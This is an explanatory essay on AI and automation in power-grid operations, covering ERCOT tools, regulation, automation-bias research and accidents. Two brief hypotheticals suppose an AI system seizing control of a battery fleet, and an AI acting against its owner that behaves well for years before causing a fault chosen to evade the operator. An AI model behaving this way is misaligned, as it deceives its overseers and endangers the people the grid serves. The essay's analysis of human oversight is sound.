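Most of the AI now in use on the grid makes forecasts. By August 2025 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had built two machine-learning tools, one to predict how much energy the state's batteries will hold and the other how much power its large flexible customers will use. Each tool averages the forecasts of seven models, and a neural network adds another forecast in some extreme weather. The forecasts run from two hours to a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find the bad data behind price anomalies.

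Its list of possible future uses is longer. Learned models could warn operators when the weather makes forecasts less reliable, trace the source of an oscillation, or correct the existing prediction of spinning energy. They could also speed up the calculations that check whether the grid would survive particular failures. These calculations now take so long that ERCOT has to limit how many failures it studies in real time, so faster software might give operators a better view of what could go wrong.

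ERCOT suggests that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could sift through measurements during an emergency and recommend actions such as cutting off customers' power. It also warns that these models have little training in power engineering, aren't designed to respect physical laws, and lack safety guardrails. It recommends using them only as aids, with expert oversight.

Other companies are trying similar things. Google and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, have partnered on forecasting, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. California's grid operator has tested software from the company OATI that reads and summarises reports of equipment outages, which staff otherwise have to search by hand. According to OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, this kind of tool helps by condensing large amounts of data into something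 an operator can act on, "not by replacing the operator".

OATI sells the product, so its account is likely to be favourable. Operators do need help with alarms, though, since they may face hundreds after a major failure. But a summary could leave out the alarm that mattered. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, includes a reluctance to simplify among the habits of organisations that run hazardous systems with few accidents. A summarising tool has to simplify, so operators would need the full list of alarms beside the summary and time to consult it.

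No American grid company appears to have reported letting AI send commands to high-voltage equipment. But a forecast can largely determine the outcome even when the operator makes every decision. Suppose a machine-learning model overestimates how much energy the batteries will hold at 8 p.m. on a hot day. At noon, the operator expects no shortage and leaves off a gas plant that takes six hours to start. By the time the error is obvious, he still has the authority to start the plant, but it can't be running in time for that evening.

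Many battery owners use commercial software, some of which uses machine learning, to choose the prices at which they offer to charge or discharge. ERCOT's dispatch program then turns those offers into instructions. Automated decisions therefore already move power on the Texas grid, within limits that the dispatch program sets. ERCOT also lists predicting battery behavior as one of its own possible uses of machine learning.

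### What NERC requires of AI

NERC's main early statement on AI in grid operations was a non-binding white paper of November 2024, which treated AI as support for operators' decisions and favoured having people review its output. Newer work has mostly been educational. In March 2026, for example, Texas RE gave a public talk on examples of AI in grid operations and how to reduce their risks (Texas RE, 2026). NERC seems to have no mandatory standard that requires a person to review an AI's recommendations or specifies how careful that review must be.

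Cybersecurity is currently the main obstacle to using AI in grid control. Large AI models usually run in the cloud, but NERC's rules on protecting critical computers date from a time when companies kept those computers in their own buildings. ERCOT thinks NERC may need to revise some definitions before control systems can use cloud computing. ERCOT also reports that much of its data is incomplete or hard to reach and that few of its staff have experience with machine learning. These obstacles are temporary, because companies can buy computers, hire specialists and clean up data, and NERC has been working on changes for cloud services.

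Utility Dive reports that some people in the industry worry algorithms could bypass humans. It also reports a prediction by Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute that rapid adoption of AI may make things that are impossible today standard practice within a few years. New York auditors who examined utilities' use of AI saw a risk in their "growing dependency" on it. Dependency is the more immediate worry, because PER-003 would keep a certified person at the desk but would not ensure that the person could still work without the tool.

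### Equipment that no certified operator runs

PER-003 applies to the three kinds of control centre. Much of the equipment that can disturb the grid lies outside them, and software controls more of it every year.

Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose behaviour depends on their settings. In a February rule, FERC (2026) explained that inverters without suitable settings may reduce output, stop briefly or disconnect when voltage or frequency varies. That can turn a small disturbance into a large one. FERC had already directed NERC to write new standards for resources that connect through inverters.

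NERC long dealt mainly with large power stations, typically those above about 75 megawatts. It has since created a registration category, "Category 2", for smaller inverter-based plants, generally those of at least 20 megawatts that connect at 60,000 volts or more. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter June 2026* (2026) points companies to guidance on this category and on when batteries fall within NERC's main definition of the high-voltage grid. Owners of Category 2 plants will have to meet technical standards, but the people or programs that run the plants don't need certificates.

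NERC's standards don't apply to home equipment such as thermostats, car chargers and batteries, because Section 215 excludes local distribution, the low-voltage network that serves streets and houses. A company that controlled 550,000 home batteries, at 5 kilowatts each, could withdraw 2.75 GW with a single command, as much as the failure in the frequency example. This might happen because of a faulty update, or because a hacker or an AI system had taken over the company's servers. No law would require the company to have a certified operator, and the control centre might see only the effect. ERCOT has suggested using machine learning to detect small local generators from drops in demand at substations, which implies that it can't reliably observe them directly.

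Large data centres are the most urgent case. In July 2024 a fault in northern Virginia led data centres to switch about 1,500 megawatts of demand to their own backup supplies almost simultaneously. The eastern grid is big enough to absorb that, but sudden losses of demand raise frequency and voltage, and data centres keep getting larger. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes rapid changes, sudden drops and oscillations in their demand, all of which can limit operators' ability to respond in real time.

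According to *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026), NERC responded by setting up a task force in 2024, then issuing an incident review, a white paper and a second-level alert in 2025. It found the industry's answers inadequate. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of the roughly 33,000 megawatts of data-centre demand that NERC examined would behave in a disturbance. Without such predictions, operators can hardly plan for the loss of that demand.

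The alert that followed in May 2026 was level 3, NERC's highest. NERC planned to send it to grid planners, transmission owners and the three kinds of control centre, with 30 questions to answer by 3 August (NERC, 2026). Data centres weren't on the list because they weren't registered with NERC, which left them outside its authority. A guideline published the same month was voluntary. *Recent NERC Action Regarding Large Load* (2026), a summary from New York's reliability council (NYSRC), called the guideline an interim step because useful standards did not yet exist.

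On 16 July 2026, FERC directed NERC to file mandatory standards for computing loads, according to *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads* (Patel, 2026). NERC has also drawn up definitions that would let it register the companies involved. PJM (2026), which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, presented the definitions in September. They cover sites used mainly for computing, including AI training and cryptocurrency mining. A "Computational Load Operator" is "the entity that operates" such a site, so a company can be one, and the definition doesn't require a certified person on duty.

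## Can people who mostly monitor still take over?

A reactor operator can keep her licence active by watching instruments for seven shifts a quarter, and an airline pilot may fly by hand for less than ten minutes on a trip. Their employers still count on them to take over when the automation fails. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the best-known argument for doubting that they can. It is a short paper about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from cockpits.

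### Bainbridge's argument

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets the rest, which usually means watching the equipment and taking over when something unusual happens.
2. Taking over is harder than ordinary operation, because by then something has probably gone wrong. The operator needs more skill than usual, and should have less to do than usual.
3. Skill at the controls fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for years may be a novice again.
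4. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. People struggle to recall what they seldom use, and they never properly learn what they have only heard in a classroom.
5. Good decisions also depend on knowing what the plant is doing right now. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act at once can't do that.
6. Automation therefore removes the easy work that prepared operators for the hard work, and leaves them the hard work.

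Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

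Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't repeat its reasoning in time to check it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is odd to rely on that judgement to spot a bad result.

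Bainbridge recommends practice on a simulator, but points out that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of. She would teach operators general strategies for solving problems, because companies otherwise train people to follow procedures and then expect them to think for themselves when no procedure applies. The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, since its operators get the least practice at work.

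Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. More than 40 years later, most of those people must have retired.

Her argument gives good reasons to expect people to take over badly, but we can't tell from it how badly, because that depends on how quickly each skill fades and how much warning the operator gets.

### Losing track of the system

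Researchers call an operator "out of the loop" when automation controls the system and the operator only watches. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The program then failed. Low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants kept more awareness when the automation left them more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

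That result supports the fifth step of Bainbridge's argument and suggests automating only part of a task as a remedy. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they drifted to the centre of a screen. Depending on how the task was divided, the computer helped to watch the boxes, think up a strategy, choose one or carry it out. During two of the four ten-minute trials, it handed the whole task back to the student three times, for a minute each time.

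Students dealt with the most boxes when they planned and the computer helped carry out the plan. They dealt with fewer when they planned with the computer than when they planned alone. But they let the most boxes through when they worked entirely by hand.

Endsley and Kaber (1999) found in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that students recovered worse from automation failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions, even though this help had raised their scores when everything worked. Students had better awareness and a lighter workload when the computer chose among the options, so automation doesn't always leave people less aware. With thirty students and ten levels of automation, the experiment could only detect fairly large effects.

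Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found similar results when they combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation did more of the task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. On EASA's scale for aviation AI, this is roughly the step from informing the pilot (level 1A) to suggesting what to do (level 1B), although the human still makes the decision at level 1B.

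Johnson (2025), writing about industrial systems, treats this trade-off as an established result, but Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that large technical systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways their parts don't reveal. The objection has some force, because a reactor crew can fall back on procedures, colleagues and years of experience, which a student who has spent an hour with coloured boxes lacks. But a reactor can fail in far more confusing ways than a box on a screen, so the experiments could also understate the difficulty of taking over.

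### Following a wrong instruction

An operator who is paying attention may still follow the automation when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or to miss what it fails to report. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the standard experiment. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises the published version.

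Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, and said that the gauges and map were always correct.

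The flights contained 100 events. On six, the aid gave no alert when it should have. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. On another six, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map. Students followed these instructions 65 per cent of the time, and all but one student followed at least one.

Excessive trust doesn't fully explain this, because the students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. It announced 94 per cent of events, but those who used it guessed 81 per cent on average. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both sorts.

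The aid still improved the overall result. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid was right. A company that looked only at the total would be justified in installing it.

Professional pilots make similar mistakes. In a simulator based on the Boeing 747-400, researchers reminded pilots that they could check five other signs of fire, then set off a false engine-fire message. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today. Afterwards the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

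Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in a 1998 study were likely to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. An investigator who interviewed one of these pilots could easily conclude that the pilot had checked.

In the same study, telling pilots they would have to account for their performance did not significantly affect it. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only when they reanalysed the data, and careful people may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. The results at least cast doubt on the idea that a rule can make people vigilant by naming them responsible.

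Skitka compared equal numbers of one-person and two-person crews in an experiment with 144 students. The second member made no difference to either kind of error. The co-pilots also had to do 75 multiplication problems, which distracted them, but probably no more than a busy cockpit would. The result weakens the argument that two-pilot crews are safer because each pilot catches the other's mistakes, at least when both are looking at the same automated prompt. The experiment did not test the benefit of having a second pilot when one is incapacitated.

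### Which skills last

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested what airline pilots could still do by themselves in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours on the study, most of it in a simulator at a NASA research centre. The experimenters turned automation on and off and graded how well the pilots held their course, height and speed. About every two minutes, they also asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

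The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skills. During the arrival, with the autopilot off and no computed guidance on the display, they strayed off course once in 48 occasions. They let their speed drift seven times in 48, compared with four with the automation on. Yet only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying that way. They were rustier in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, but the researchers found few serious errors overall.

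Then the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, something none of them had practised recently. In a separate test, the experimenters made instruments fail and secretly switched off the system that normally warns of such failures.

| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who failed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio to a beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
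| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Hold height with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 |
| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings were false | 15 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation without error. Nearly all of them worked the radio easily, but they had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, tasks the computer normally did for them.

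When instruments failed, almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not look at the other altimeters or heading indicators, which were working. When the airspeed readings failed, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the stall warning four times or more, and one set it off 13 times.

Casner explained the difference to Inside Science by comparing flying by hand to tying shoes or riding a bicycle, which people learn by repetition and rarely forget. Navigation and diagnosis require a pilot to stop and think. A 1971 experiment found the same division in pilots who had not flown for four months. The pattern seems fairly general among people, which matters for reactor and grid operators because the hard part of taking over in their work is nearly all thinking.

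Other evidence on manual skill is less reassuring. The Flight Safety Foundation describes tests in which pilots had weaker manual skills than they believed. It also describes a 1998 Australian survey in which 43 per cent of pilots said their manual flying had declined since they moved to advanced aircraft. These findings are compatible with Casner's if pilots can get rusty without becoming unsafe. However, all of Casner's pilots had trained thoroughly in basic instrument flying, and according to the study, its results may not hold for pilots whose initial training in it was less thorough.

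The thinking skills also seem to depend on what pilots do while the automation works. Casner's pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, and 7 per cent when flying with neither autopilot nor computed guidance. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and variation in wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors. The study had 16 pilots, so this is suggestive at best. Pilots who watch the automation closely may keep their skills, or better pilots may find flying more interesting.

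The study had not tested the same pilots earlier, so it can't prove that they had ever been better. Their co-pilot carried out instructions but, unlike a real one, never pointed out a problem. Today's crews may handle false airspeed readings better, because the FAA has since made airlines train for them.

### What restores them

Practice has to resemble the emergency to help. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings during their airline's regular training did no better than those who hadn't. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few faults, so pilots learn those faults but not how to diagnose unfamiliar ones. They suggest more practice at navigation and diagnosis, some of it on ordinary computers instead of a full simulator.

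The NRC's rules for large reactors seem to meet this standard well because they require yearly operating tests and practice in handling instrument failures. NERC's rules seem to meet it poorly, since an employer may have to verify some of a grid operator's skills only once.

Warnings about automation bias had a partial effect in Skitka's second experiment. Students who learned about both types of error beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they were no better at catching events the aid did not flag. Neither telling students they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. A regulator who required such a reminder on every AI recommendation would probably achieve nothing.

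Display design can also help. Bainbridge recommends showing target values beside actual ones and designing automation to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. She also passes on a suggestion that plants wire the most important instruments directly to the display, bypassing the computer. This would give operators the independent information they need for real control and keep them used to reading it.

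Bainbridge argues that for operators to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this makes it perform worse. Companies are unlikely to accept worse performance voluntarily. She also suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, and says that if this idea is "laughable", the company must provide simulator practice.

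### Grid operators and AI

Operators of the high-voltage grid have more practice than the other two professions at making decisions without automatic control. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024), a review from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that people still carry out most control actions in grid control rooms, often by talking to one another. Experienced operators recognise a pattern from earlier events, think of one action that might work, and imagine its effects before trying it. They consider another only if the first looks inadequate.

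Grid operators check their ideas with software that simulates the network. An operator knows without help that switching in a capacitor will raise the voltage nearby, but estimating by how much is very difficult when the grid is in an unusual state, which is when the answer matters most. So an operator can still make decisions if an AI tool fails, but may make poor ones if the simulation software also fails.

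Anderson and colleagues describe operators as sceptical of new technology and unwilling to use tools that aren't extremely consistent. This should protect them from automation bias for a while. But Skitka's students were sceptical too, and operators will have less reason to stay sceptical of a tool that has been right for several years.

The laboratory now uses its simulated control room to study and train working operators. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes sessions with four utilities in which a trainer stopped periodically to ask what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, then rated the answers from 1 to 5. The ratings missed much of what operators were thinking, because operators moved quickly from understanding a situation to planning a response. Alarms were also a problem, especially for operators who rotated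 between desks.

A newer 12-hour course teaches critical thinking, and researchers plan to record which screens an operator opens after an event such as a generator failure. They compare the list with the best sequence using two scores:

content accuracy = shared steps ÷ (shared steps + extra steps + missing steps)

order accuracy = longest run of shared steps in the right order ÷ shared steps

Steps can count as being in the right order even if they are not consecutive. Suppose the best sequence is the alarm list, the network diagram and then the generation display. An operator who opens the alarm list, the generation display, the network diagram and a voltage chart has three shared steps and one extra, so her content accuracy is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order, so she scores 67 per cent for order. Comparing steps in this way could help researchers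 study automation bias, because it would reveal an operator who reached the right answer by accepting a recommendation without looking at anything else.

Fallon also describes an AI course for people without technical training. In one exercise, operators learn where a machine-learning tool tends to fail by sorting examples it classified correctly from ones it got wrong. This training is more specific than a general warning, so it might do more than Skitka's did. The laboratory doesn't appear to have reported yet whether it helps operators catch an AI's mistakes.

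Most experiments on automation bias used simple aids that issued short prompts. A language model can add a fluent explanation to its recommendation. The explanation might help an operator spot an error in the recommendation, or it might make a wrong recommendation more convincing. The older results can't show which effect is larger.

### When does a person make the system safer?

Anyone who can stop the automation when it is wrong can also stop it when it is right. A simple model, which is this reference's own, compares the two effects. Suppose that:

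- the automation errs with probability p in each operation;
- the human corrects an error with probability d;
- the human harmfully intervenes in a sound operation with probability f.

If an uncorrected error and a harmful intervention do equal damage, the human reduces the total harm only when

p × d > (1 − p) × f

A system that carries out 10 million operations with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 makes 1,000 errors. An operator who catches half of them prevents 500, so she helps as long as she spoils fewer than 500 sound operations. The share of sound operations she spoils, f, must therefore stay below about 5 in 100,000.

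Now the manufacturer improves the system until it errs once in a million operations. In 10 million operations it makes ten errors, and the operator prevents five. To prevent more errors than she causes, she must spoil fewer than five sound operations, so f must stay below about 5 in 10 million. Automation that is better on average therefore weakens the safety case for keeping a human, because even if she is as good as before, she has 99 per cent fewer errors to catch and about as many sound operations she could spoil.

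Her performance will probably also change. If Bainbridge is right, rarer errors give her less practice and so lower d, which lowers the acceptable f still further. A company would also find it very hard to show that she meets the standard. To be 95 per cent confident that f is below 5 in 10 million, it would need about 6 million sound operations without a harmful intervention.

Skitka's first experiment roughly illustrates this with real people. The aid was silent or wrong on 12 of the 100 events, so p was 0.12. Students got 47 per cent of those right, so d was 0.47. They got about 5.6 per cent of the other 88 wrong, which can stand in for f, although many of these errors were probably failures to respond rather than active interference. Together, the students and the aid scored 88.7 per cent. An aid connected directly to the buttons would have scored 88 per cent, so the students added less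 than one correct response per 100 events. With the same d and f, they would have lowered the score if the aid had erred on fewer than about 11 events in 100.

The assumption of equal harms is wrong for many systems. If a missed error does 1,000 times as much damage as a needless intervention, the acceptable f is 1,000 times higher, or about 5 in 10,000 for the improved system above. Tripping a reactor is a reasonable example, because an unnecessary trip mostly costs money. The case for giving a human a shutdown switch is therefore much stronger than the case for letting one take over an automatic landing near the ground, where a mistaken intervention might cause a crash.

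The model fails when errors are hidden from the operator. If her only display comes from the faulty software, d is close to zero however skilled she is. The measured value of p will also be too low, because undetected errors aren't counted. A company that has stopped noticing faults could then conclude that its automation has become too reliable to need an operator.

The model also fails for deliberate errors, because p and d are averages over past operations. Suppose a hacker, or an AI system acting against its owner's wishes, controls the software that dispatches generators. The software could work perfectly for two years until the attacker uses it to cause a fault on a hot evening, when reserves are low and the operator already faces 200 alarms. An estimate of p from those two years would be near zero and would be no guide to the risk that evening. The operator's d, measured on random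 faults in a simulator, would be almost as uninformative, because the attacker would have picked a fault she was unlikely to catch.

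## What happened in accidents where people and automation disagreed?

The students in Skitka's study risked only a low score when they followed a faulty aid. In seven well-documented events between 1979 and 2025, operators and pilots running real equipment faced automation that was wrong, missing or confusing.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the automation was right and the operators overruled it.

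- **4:00 a.m., 28 March.** Pumps that supply water to the steam generators stop. Pressure in the reactor rises, a relief valve opens, and the protection system trips the reactor within seconds. The valve should then close, but it sticks open and cooling water escapes.
- **4:02.** Emergency pumps start automatically and force water into the reactor.
- **About 4:05.** The operators stop one of these pumps and throttle the flow from the rest.
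- **5:14 to 5:41.** They turn off the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating.
- **6:22.** An operator closes a backup valve, apparently at the suggestion of a supervisor who has come in for the next shift. The leak stops.

A light on the control panel had gone out when the relief valve lost the power holding it open. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but it meant only that the power was off. According to the NRC, no instrument showed how much water covered the core either. The crew judged this from the water level in the pressuriser, a connected tank with a cushion of steam at the top that keeps the pressure steady.

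The water level in the pressuriser was high and rising because the stuck valve was at the top of the tank and water was flowing towards it. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, since they would then lose control of the pressure. So they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission, which investigated the accident, concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

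The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* reports that the reactor was losing about 700 gallons of water a minute through the valve and over 100 through another line, while one pump added 50. The net loss was therefore more than 750 gallons a minute, and about half the core melted. The full emergency flow would have exceeded the losses.

The crew had more than two hours, full authority and working controls. Their training met the NRC's standards, but their simulator could not reproduce this failure. A trainee who knew nothing about pressurisers might have done less harm, because she would have had no reason to touch the pumps.

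### Qantas 72, 2008

On a flight from Singapore to Perth, the flight computers of an Airbus A330 put the aircraft into a dive that the pilots had not commanded.

At 12:40 p.m. on 7 October, at 37,000 feet, one of three units that supply air and motion data began sending false spikes. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes later, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by commanding the nose down. The angle of attack is the angle at which air meets the wing, and the wing stalls if it gets too high. The command was meant to prevent a stall, but the aircraft was not stalling.

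The captain pulled back on his sidestick, and at first the aircraft did not respond. The automatic nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, and then he regained control. A second, smaller dive followed within three minutes. By then at least 110 of the 303 passengers had been hurt, many of them thrown against the ceiling. The crew flew the aircraft by hand to Learmonth, a remote airfield, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

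The designers had planned for false data by having the computers keep using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds when one unit's readings differed sharply from the others'. But the computers could accept another spike if it arrived just as that period ended. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

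The pilots probably could not have prevented the injuries, since the first dive was over almost before the captain could act. Their skill mattered over the next 50 minutes, when they had to land an aircraft whose warnings they could no longer trust.

### Air France 447, 2009

Eight months later another A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time and come from the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigator.

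- **About 2:02 a.m., 1 June.** The captain leaves the cockpit to rest. Two co-pilots remain.
- **2:10:05.** Ice crystals block the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnects, and the computers stop protecting the aircraft against a stall.
- **The next minute.** The co-pilot at the controls pulls the nose up. The aircraft climbs from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, losing speed, and the stall warning starts to sound.
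- **About 2:11:40.** The captain returns. The aircraft is now falling fast with its nose still up.
- **2:14:28.** It hits the Atlantic, killing everyone aboard.

The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. If the co-pilots had held the pitch and engine power steady, the aircraft would very likely have kept flying until the ice melted. They had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with false airspeed readings, and neither said aloud that the aircraft had stalled.

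The design of the stall warning made recovery harder. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Later, when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. It stopped when he wrongly raised the nose. At times the displays also guided him to raise the nose. His colleague could not feel the co-pilot's inputs through his own sidestick.

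This case best fits Bainbridge's argument. The automation handled a long, quiet flight, then returned control to the crew when its data failed. The override gave the co-pilot full command of the controls, but his inputs stalled the aircraft.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted on the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor. A pilot could reverse the tail movement with a thumb switch, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high. Pulling back on the control column, which interrupts some unwanted tail movements on a 737, did not stop MCAS.

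Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company expected crews to treat any MCAS malfunction as a runaway tail motor, a fault they already trained for, and to turn the motor off with two cutout switches.

On 28 October 2018, the first crew to face the malfunction was flying a Lion Air 737 MAX with a badly calibrated sensor from Bali to Jakarta when its MCAS software began pushing the nose down. A third pilot happened to be travelling in the cockpit. The crew used the cutout switches to turn off the tail motor, adjusted the tail with a hand-turned wheel and completed the flight. Their written report mentioned faulty speed and altitude readings but left out the stall warning and the use of the cutout switches, so neither the engineers nor the next crew learned how serious the fault was.

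Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta in the same aircraft at 6:20 the next morning. A false stall warning shook the captain's column from takeoff. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to lower the nose, and the captain reversed it more than 20 times while the first officer searched the checklists for a procedure that matched the symptoms. The captain then handed the controls to the first officer, who made shorter corrections that did not cancel out the movement of the tail. The aircraft hit the sea at about 6:32, killing 189 people.

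In 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the reliance on one sensor, the missing information about MCAS, and the crew's poor coordination. In its own review that year, America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out a flaw in Boeing's simulator tests, which exposed pilots to unwanted tail movements but not to the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off.

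After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches, which turn off the motor that moves the tail. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the tail. By then the tail was pushing the nose down and the engines were still at takeoff power. As the aircraft accelerated, the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too stiff to turn. After more than two and a half minutes, the crew seem to have turned the motor back on, probably to get the thumb switch working again. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

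Investigators disagreed about this crew. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the pilots' failure to reduce engine power. Reducing it might have kept the wheel movable. Both claims can be true, because the override Boeing relied on worked only within a range of speeds, and pilots had not been told clearly where that range ended.

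### The North American blackout, 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, nobody in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, knew that the alarm software had stopped. The times here come from the 2004 report of the joint American and Canadian task force.

- **2:14 p.m.** The alarm software stops working. The screens still show measurements, but no new alarms appear.
- **3:05 to 3:41.** Three major lines sag into trees and disconnect. Operators get no alarm for any of them.
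- **3:42.** An operator tells the company's IT staff that the alarms seem to have failed.
- **4:06.** A fourth major line disconnects. It has touched nothing, but its relay reacts to heavy current and low voltage as if there were a fault.
- **4:13.** The cascade is largely over. About 50 million people have lost power.

The IT staff had known since before 3 p.m. that the computers running the alarms were having problems. They restarted one without asking the operators whether the alarms had come back. The organisation that oversaw the wider region was little help because its analysis program was down for most of the afternoon. A technician had turned off the program's automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to turn them back on.

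At 2:32 a neighbouring utility telephoned FirstEnergy's operators to ask about a line the two companies shared, which had briefly disconnected and reconnected. The operators had no alarm for it, so they saw no sign of trouble. This shows that independent information may help little if operators trust the automation more than the person on the phone.

The task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this, and they had an hour to do it after the first line was lost, including 24 minutes after the call to the IT staff. But for most of that hour the grid seemed fine to them, so they saw no reason to black out their own customers.

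### The Iberian blackout, 2025

The operators in Spain had working screens but much less time. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026.

The blackout began with high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid's electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils unrelated to nuclear reactors.

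- **12:03 and 12:19 p.m., 28 April.** Voltage and power flows start to swing back and forth, for about five minutes the first time and three the second. Operators take measures that stop the swings but raise the voltage.
- **12:32:00.** The voltage starts to climb. Large solar and wind plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts over the next 48 seconds.
- **12:32:57.** A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, removing 355 megawatts of generation.
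- **12:33:16 to 12:33:18.** Plants producing another 1,655 megawatts disconnect.
- **12:33:19.** Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Relays start cutting off customers.
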